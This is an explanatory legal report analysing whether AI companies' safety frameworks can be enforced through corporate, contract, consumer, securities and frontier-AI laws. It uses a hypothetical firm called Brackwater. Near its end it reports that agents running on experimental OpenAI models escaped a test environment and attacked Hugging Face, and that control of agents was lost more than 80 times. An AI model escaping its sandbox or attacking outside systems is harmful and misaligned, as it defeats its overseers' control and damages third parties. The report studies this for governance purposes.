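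Shareholders could still go to court, because a lawsuit doesn't require a majority of votes. If Anthropic listed on a national exchange, its shareholders could meet Delaware's ownership test with $2 million in shares instead of 2% of the company. Many investors who currently can't sue would then be able to, but their chances of winning wouldn't improve.

Anthropic's shares had not begun trading by mid-November 2026, when The Next Web reported on a public statement calling the company unsafe ahead of its offering. OpenAI also reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

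### What each possible enforcer can compel

| Enforcer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | The foundation can replace the PBC's directors. Holders of 2% together can sue over a failure to balance, with poor odds. | Holders of 2% together can sue over a failure to balance, or of $2 million in stock after a listing, with poor odds. Large, long-standing holders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. The founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. |
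| Director | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Under *Holt*, a dissenting nonprofit director could probably sue over a breach of charitable trust. | The board can stop a model by majority vote. A director who loses the vote has no special right to sue under Delaware's PBC law. |
| Trustee | No separate trustees; the nonprofit's directors fill the role. | The LTBT can change a majority of the board, but cannot order a pause. |
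| Donor | A donor who gave on stated conditions can sue in time to enforce them, on one federal judge's reading of California law. | Nothing, as there is no charity to give to. |
| Attorney general | California can enforce the memorandum in court and supervise the charity's assets. Delaware can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. | Nothing under charity law, unless a court treated the LTBT as charitable. Other laws still apply. |
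| Member of the public | Nothing directly, but anyone can ask an attorney general to act. | Nothing under the company's mission or the trust. |

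## Can a published safety promise be enforced as a contract or punished as a false statement?

A safety promise on a company's website is rarely a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in exchange for it. It can be an unlawful false statement, but mainly when it describes something specific that the company isn't doing. The relevant American rules come from contract, consumer-protection and securities law, and they apply whether or not the company is a benefit corporation or is controlled by a charity.

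### Who was promised anything?

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side must give or promise something in exchange for what the other offers. If Brackwater posts "We will pause" on its website, it asks for nothing in return, and a customer who pays it $20 a month is buying a chatbot, not the promise. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them, and "will pause" leaves open how long the pause lasts and what would end it.

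Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA after the September 11, 2001 attacks, although the privacy policy on its website restricted such sharing. Passengers sued for breach of contract. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the case in 2004, holding that general statements of policy are not contracts and noting that the passengers did not claim to have read the privacy policy.

"We may pause" fails even sooner as a contract, because it is an illusory promise, one that leaves the speaker free to choose whether to act. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a woman guaranteed her husband's debt, and the creditor said in return that he would hold the note "until such time as I want my money". He waited about two years, but New York's highest court held that the woman owed him nothing, because he had been free to demand payment the next day and so had promised nothing.

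Under section 77 of the Restatement, a promise that lets the speaker choose between several acts normally counts as consideration only if each act would have counted by itself. If Brackwater says "We may pause", it can pause or carry on, and carrying on gives the other side nothing.

Brackwater's second draft, "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable", would be easier to enforce in a signed contract than on a website. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land if he could find tenants on terms "satisfactory" to him. California's supreme court held that this was a real promise, because he had to judge the leases in good faith. A customer with Brackwater's sentence in a contract could therefore sue if emails showed that executives thought the risk unacceptable but pretended otherwise. Brackwater would probably not be liable for an honest but reckless judgement.

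A power to amend can also make a promise illusory. In 2009, a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in Blockbuster's online terms because the company could change them at any time. A safety framework that its author can change on the day of publication has much the same defect.

### Reliance without a bargain

Under promissory estoppel, set out in Section 90 of the Restatement of Contracts, a promise can be binding without consideration. The company must reasonably have expected the promise to lead somebody to act, somebody must have acted because of it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice.

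Employees probably have the best case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Suppose a researcher turned down an extra $2 million from a rival because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The researcher would have given up money by relying on the policy, and Anthropic could have foreseen that the policy would attract staff. The person who led the rewrite conceded, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this.

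Anthropic's best defence is in the same post. The company could always revise the policy, and it had said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A judge could decide that nobody should have relied on a promise that came with that warning.

California's courts have also let employers withdraw promises of this kind. Pacific Bell told its managers in 1986 that it would find them other jobs if it eliminated theirs, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 without showing such a change. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's supreme court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without taking away vested benefits. The notice requirement might be a problem for Anthropic, which no longer promises to publish changes before they take effect. Even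 so, section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so the researcher might get some money but would be unlikely to get an order to stop training.

### Promises to a named party

A signed agreement with one other party avoids most of these problems. The closest example is OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, in which OpenAI accepted duties about safety decisions and the attorney general agreed not to object to the company's restructuring.

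Customer contracts have tended to restrict the customer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a limit does not require Anthropic to pause anything. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. A customer with enough bargaining power could also demand a safety term. No AI company appears to have published a customer contract that makes its whole safety framework binding.

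Elon Musk sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, six months before he filed the federal case that went to trial. He argued both that OpenAI had broken a contract and that he had relied on its promises. He said a "Founding Agreement" obliged OpenAI to develop AGI openly and for humanity's benefit. No single signed document contained this agreement, so he pieced it together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on either argument.

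### A broken policy as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can challenge a safety promise as deceptive without showing that it is a contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that any consumer lost money.

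Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers. It then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC charged that breaking the first policy was deceptive and that the retroactive change was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004, giving up the $4,608 it had earned and accepting an order not to make such changes retroactively without customers' consent.

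Gateway settled, so no court tested the theory in that case. But in 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey let the FTC pursue a deception claim against the hotel group Wyndham, which had promised to protect guests' data with "industry standard practices" before hackers broke in three times. So a fairly loose phrase can be enough if there is an outside standard to measure it against. "Adequate safeguards" against a catastrophe would be harder to measure, because the AI industry has no settled standard.

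Suppose Brackwater states that before release it tests whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and then releases one untested. The FTC would have to show that consumers would take the statement as a description of what Brackwater does, that it was untrue, and that it was material, meaning that it mattered to them. The FTC presumes that express claims about a product are material, which would help it show the last of these. Materiality would probably be harder to show for a promise to stop training the next model, because few people choose a chatbot on the grounds that its maker would halt work on a later one, though a hospital might choose a supplier partly for its caution.

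The Gateway case does not stop a company from weakening its safety framework for the future. Gateway's customers had already handed over their data under the old promise, whereas a chatbot's customers have usually given nothing in return for a promise to pause. If Brackwater announces that it has dropped its testing promise before releasing an untested model, the old promise no longer misleads anyone.

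Private citizens cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC can decide not to act. A first violation often leads only to an order, though breaking that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Individuals can bring some claims under state law, but California's unfair-competition law, for example, requires them to have lost money or property.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC in March 2023 to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. Its complaint relied heavily on the FTC's own guidance and on dangers that OpenAI had disclosed, rather than on any violation of a safety framework. Families who have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of users have mainly argued that the products were defective or that the companies were negligent. No court appears to have decided whether violating a frontier safety framework is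 deceptive.

### Puffery and checkable facts

Securities law protects investors against false or misleading statements of material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Judges treat vague praise and aspiration as "puffery", on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it.

The insurer Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed integrity. In January 2016 the US government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers for serious breaches of the programme's rules. The share price fell and investors sued. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeal court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case. It found the statements too tentative and generic for investors to rely on, and called those in the code of ethics "a textbook example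 of puffery".

The same court had reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour environmental teams in the prospectus for its share offering. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to stop serious pollution. The court let them sue because the detail would have reassured a reader that the measures were working reasonably well. Investors in Massey Energy won a similar ruling in West Virginia in 2012, after an explosion killed 29 miners. Massey had published accident rates as evidence of its safety. The case later settled for $265 million.

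A promise to pause is harder to challenge as false than a description of equipment, because it concerns the future. If Brackwater sincerely plans to pause and changes its mind two years later, its original statement was not false. An investor would have to show that Brackwater never meant it, or knew of something that made it misleading. The procedural sentences in a safety framework are therefore the best basis for a lawsuit, since a statement like "We test every model before release" becomes false once the company skips a test.

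### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, opens by describing the company's corporate structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Under *Singh*, a court would probably treat this general commitment as puffery, though the details of the structure can be checked.

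The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned of two opposite dangers from its approach to safety. Its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But safety measures could also slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic can therefore point to a warning that covers the result whether it later loosens or tightens the RSP.

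Other statements are specific enough to test. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. It also told them in November, as Zinner reported, that it had met the RSP's threshold for highly capable models. If either statement were false, an investor would have a much better argument than one based on a "commitment to safety".

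Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Before the filing, The State of AI had warned that doing so was legally risky because a serving leader of Anthropic's alignment science was already on record with a more alarming view. This would not prove that the filing was false, since colleagues can disagree honestly, but a plaintiff's lawyer could start building a case from it.

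Cautious wording can mislead investors. Facebook warned that improper access to its users' data "could" harm its business when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. A federal appeals court in California held in 2023 that investors could sue, because Facebook had presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's warning that safeguards may not keep pace would be misleading if the company knew, when it filed, that they had already fallen seriously behind.

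An investor could probably show that safety matters to the share price. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office helps manage the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its initial public offering until it resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on November 19. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress's usual protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But the law calculates these buyers' losses using a purchase price no higher than the offering price, and the shares opened 34% above it. Someone who paid $111 and saw the price fall to $90 would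 therefore have no damages.

Securities law has a larger limit as a way to enforce safety promises, because it compensates investors who lose money. If Anthropic broke a safety promise, released a dangerous model and its shares rose, the people in danger would have no claim under securities law, and most of its investors would have no losses to recover.

### Why a lawyer would prefer "may"

Under all of these laws, a cautious lawyer would probably advise Brackwater to write "We may pause" instead of "We must pause if an outside tester reports X." The "must" wording is definite enough for a contract, can mislead a consumer, and may be too specific to count as puffery, while the "may" wording avoids all three problems. The lawyer would also suggest calling the document voluntary, reserving the right to change it, and leaving out checkable numbers. As a result, the company that tries hardest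 to make a useful promise takes on the most legal risk.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. Anthropic also lists the RSP among its "voluntary commitments", which matches the softer label it adopted in version 3.0. Legal caution may have contributed to that change, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and there is no public evidence of what its lawyers advised.

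The legal incentive to avoid firm promises is weaker than this suggests. So few people have tried to enforce a safety framework that a firm promise still carries little risk in practice, and the cost of pausing is a much bigger reason to avoid one. Vague wording also doesn't always protect a company, as Facebook found. A company can describe exactly what it has already done with little legal risk, as long as the description is true. The lawyer's advice matters most for promises about the future, including every pause clause, and it would matter even more under a statute that penalised companies for breaking their own published frameworks.

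## Do laws that make companies follow their own frameworks turn "may" into "must"?

These laws turn "will" into "must" but leave "may" unchanged. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model, a regulator can punish it for releasing the model. If the framework says only that the company may withhold the model, the company complies whether it withholds the model or releases it. California has had a law of this kind since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules go further because some of their duties apply regardless of what a company writes in its framework.

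### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of them "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out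 without meaningful human oversight.

"Comply with" gives the published text what every pause clause had lacked, an outsider who can go to court over it.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection against theft and the company's use of its own models. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no thresholds and names no safeguards. A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to use outside testers" would arguably have covered outside testing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, the legislature added a duty to hire outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed.

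SB 53 sets firmer rules for disclosure, which apply however vague a company's framework is. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

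The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban covers a company's blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the framework the law requires. It does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, a company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and "a justification" within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. Brackwater could apparently drop a promise on March 1, release the model on March 2, and publish the new text and justification on March 31. The attorney general might argue that Brackwater had to comply with the framework on its website until it replaced it, and the statute does not clearly settle this. In Hohfeld's terms, the state has a claim that the company follow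 its framework, but the company has the power to change what the framework requires.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement or misses a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not define a single violation, so a forbidden release that lasted a month might count as one violation or thirty.

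**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

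"Covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing the group. A chip engineer who noticed that Brackwater had skipped a promised test would probably fall outside it. But SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, and it makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a breach of law. The engineer can now report the skipped test to the government as a suspected violation, which was much harder when the framework was only company policy.

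### Brackwater's drafts under the new law

"We may pause" exposes Brackwater to no penalty, because it cannot fail to comply with a sentence that allows everything.

Such a law would make the commitment "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable" a little stronger. Brackwater would have to publish a summary of its test results when it released the model, so the public might learn that the model had helped three in ten novices past the hardest step in making a pathogen. The attorney general could also look for emails in which executives admitted that the risk was unacceptable. But if the executives sincerely judged the risk acceptable, Brackwater would still have complied.

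The commitment "We must pause if an outside tester reports X" becomes a legal duty. If the tester reports X and Brackwater does not pause, the attorney general can prove the violation with just the framework and the report.

Only the most useful of Brackwater's three draft sentences is likely to lead to a penalty. SB 53 sets no minimum strength for a pause clause, so Brackwater can avoid one by choosing the first draft. A company with no pause clause faces even less risk.

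The penalty is also too small to make a firm promise reliable. When Brackwater's directors voted to release a risky model, a year's delay would have cost $3 billion, or about $8.2 million a day. A single maximum penalty would equal the cost of about three hours of delay. SB 53 may therefore discourage companies from writing firm promises without making them keep the ones they write. A court finding that a company had broken its safety rules would hurt it more than the fine, because customers, investors and other regulators would read the finding, but that risk gives a cautious lawyer another reason to prefer "may".

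The law's defenders can reply that its main purpose was to produce evidence, as Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check what they say. By that standard, the reporting duties matter more than the duty to comply, and vague promises do less damage. But public bodies can check a company's claim only if it is specific enough to be proven false.

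### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much the same design. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The legislature's 2025 version went further and would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced that text with a new article, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

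Unlike California, New York will let a regulator make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that this power will belong to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could perhaps use it to make companies write more exact frameworks, and a bill introduced in May would require the office to set minimum standards.

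Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). CSIS notes that the law requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. A company in Illinois therefore cannot make outside testing optional by writing "may" in its framework.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

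Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Code's safety chapter requires signers to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, so a framework that says only "we may pause" would not meet the requirement. Signers still choose their own criteria, as under the Seoul pledge, but the Commission can investigate and disagree. The Act lets it require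 a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| What the law itself requires | A framework on ten subjects, compliance with it, risk summaries and incident reports | A framework, compliance with it, disclosures and incident reports within 72 hours | Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports and security |
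| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for missed disclosures | European Commission |
| Could it forbid a release? | Only through the company's own promise, and perhaps with the help of other laws | As in California, unless new rules add more | Yes |

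The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives New York's smaller penalty, for failing to file a required disclosure, as $1,000 a day, which would total $365,000 over a year.

California's entry in the last row needs some explanation. SB 53 provides for penalties and has no provision on court orders to stop a release, but it preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek a court order against an unlawful business practice. If a company's framework forbade a release, the attorney general could argue that going ahead was unlawful and ask a judge to stop it. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

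Congress could override the state laws entirely. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would override state rules on AI. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was the first bill to propose a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that none of the recent state bills it compared revived this duty.

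### One framework for the law and another for everything else

A company worried about legal penalties could soften its framework, or keep the ambitious text and write a second, more cautious document for the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written second documents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force and covers practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements".

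| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | A High model "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk | A model above acceptable risk "is not deployed unless" further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Stopping development | "Halt further development" at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard | No duty to stop; a model within acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development" |
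| Outside experts | OpenAI uses independent testers "when available and feasible" | "We may solicit and obtain input" |
| Rivals | OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards, on four conditions | No competitor clause |
| Changes | CEO or designee decides, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Legal team oversees; material changes go to the nonprofit's safety committee "for oversight" |

The legal document contains weaker commitments overall. In it, OpenAI describes capability tiers and gives examples, but promises only "appropriate" safeguards without specifying any for a particular tier. A risk assessment "may take place" during development, and after an incident OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective". OpenAI cites, as an example of past caution, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

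The clause on release is the main exception. "Is not deployed" sounds like a description of how OpenAI works, which a company can ordinarily change without breaking a promise. But SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with the document, so the description becomes a rule. The Code very likely explains the clause, since it requires signers to promise to proceed only when the risk is acceptable. If so, OpenAI's firmest legal promise on releasing models came from the law that sets some of the content itself. The legal text is also stricter than the voluntary one in having no competitor clause, although OpenAI could still consider rivals' models when deciding what risk is "acceptable".

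A company's wording cannot weaken a duty that comes from outside its own framework. OpenAI says it "may" use outside experts, but the Code requires signers to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. OpenAI has that duty in Europe whatever verb it uses, while in California its "may" leaves the choice to the company.

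Anthropic made the split earlier. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and since version 3.0 its Responsible Scaling Policy has left legal requirements to separate documents like this one. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns against broken ones. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and finds that it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this account, Anthropic's legally binding document is vague, while its detailed promises have no legal force. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a way to make every company spell out how it manages risk.

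A company can defend keeping two documents. OpenAI's legal framework describes the Preparedness Framework as partly an attempt to advance the science of managing severe risks, and promises made in experimental work like this may turn out to be mistaken. If OpenAI could be penalized for breaking any of them, it would probably publish fewer. A second document lets the company keep the more ambitious text, but SB 53's duty to comply doesn't cover that text.

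OpenAI's legal framework may not be completely separate from its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. According to OpenAI's legal document, the two also "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the Preparedness Framework contains the details of who approves a release. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI must follow at least those details. OpenAI would answer that it has named its legal framework and that the law requires only one.

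### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed how a company can contest even a firm rule. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to be rated High for cybersecurity. SB 53 was in force, but OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious document to hold it to. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the Preparedness Framework required.

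The disputed sentence concerns safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project reads it as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, or working for long periods without human direction. At the start of the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

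Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the sentence was not ambiguous. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, which creates another problem for its reading. If the duty begins only when a model has an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, hardly anyone could show that the duty has begun. But OpenAI disclosed the discrepancy itself, which makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding a breach.

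SB 53 has no procedure for settling such a dispute before a release, so the attorney general would have to sue afterwards and persuade a judge that the critics' reading was right. The good-faith exception covers false statements but does not mention failure to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI, though it might reduce the penalty. Neither the attorney general nor a court appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI broke the law.

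The same complaint would be much harder to bring under the legal framework OpenAI published three months later, because that document does not link misalignment safeguards to any cybersecurity tier. OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing it that way, such as meeting the requirements of the EU Code.

### The first lawsuit used older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had apparently collected no penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026. The state's first big case against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing rests on older laws. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,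 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

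OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 did not cover the attack, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, but the agents had gained access to five customer datasets. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity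 incidents*.

The attorney general might also have relied on the duty to comply with a framework, but even a plain description of a security measure leaves room for argument when the company also writes the clause on scope. OpenAI wrote in the legal framework it published less than two months before the attack that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to the outside world. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI either broke this rule or described its security misleadingly. OpenAI could answer that "by default" allows exceptions and that the document covers models used internally only "in some cases".

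The older laws avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on which document OpenAI chose to call its framework. A misleading assurance can violate the Unfair Competition Law wherever it appears. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The more important request is for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

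Four nonprofits have sued under the same law themselves rather than wait for an official to do so. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs xAI's business. It quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that they know the danger. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under this law, so the case may end before a judge considers any safety promise.

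### Compulsion without a company's promise

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model without relying on any framework. An executive order that month created only a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to models before release. But on June 12 the government issued an export-control directive that, as CSIS describes it, blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government did not have to show that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds or broken a promise, so firmer or weaker verbs in the Responsible Scaling Policy would have made no difference. The directive moved discretion over restricting the models from the company to the government.

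## What have companies done when a safety commitment came due?

Companies have kept some of their safety commitments, broken others, and rewritten several shortly before they would have applied. The two largest publicly known pauses, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and at Anthropic that November, went beyond what the companies' frameworks clearly required. Each company has mostly decided for itself what its commitments required.

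| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Duty kept | Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025); Anthropic's second Risk Report (August 2026); OpenAI's extra safeguards for Astra (August and September 2026), if its own assessment is right |
| Duty breached | Anthropic's testing rules (disclosed October 2024); xAI's deadline for a framework (February 2025); xAI's limit on lying (August 2025), though xAI says the limit did not apply; possibly Google's duty to test an updated model (February 2026), though Google says it did the tests |
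| Duty rewritten before it applied | Anthropic's duty to define its ASL-4 tests (March 2025), its security standard on insiders (May 2025) and its pause clause (February 2026) |
| Restraint no text required | OpenAI's two-week training pause (summer 2026); probably its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026); Anthropic's delay of its next training run (November 2026) |

### Late tests at Anthropic

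Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy obliged the company to test its models every three months, with a sixfold safety margin. When it replaced that version in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest tests three days late.
- It changed some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
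- In some tests, it left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
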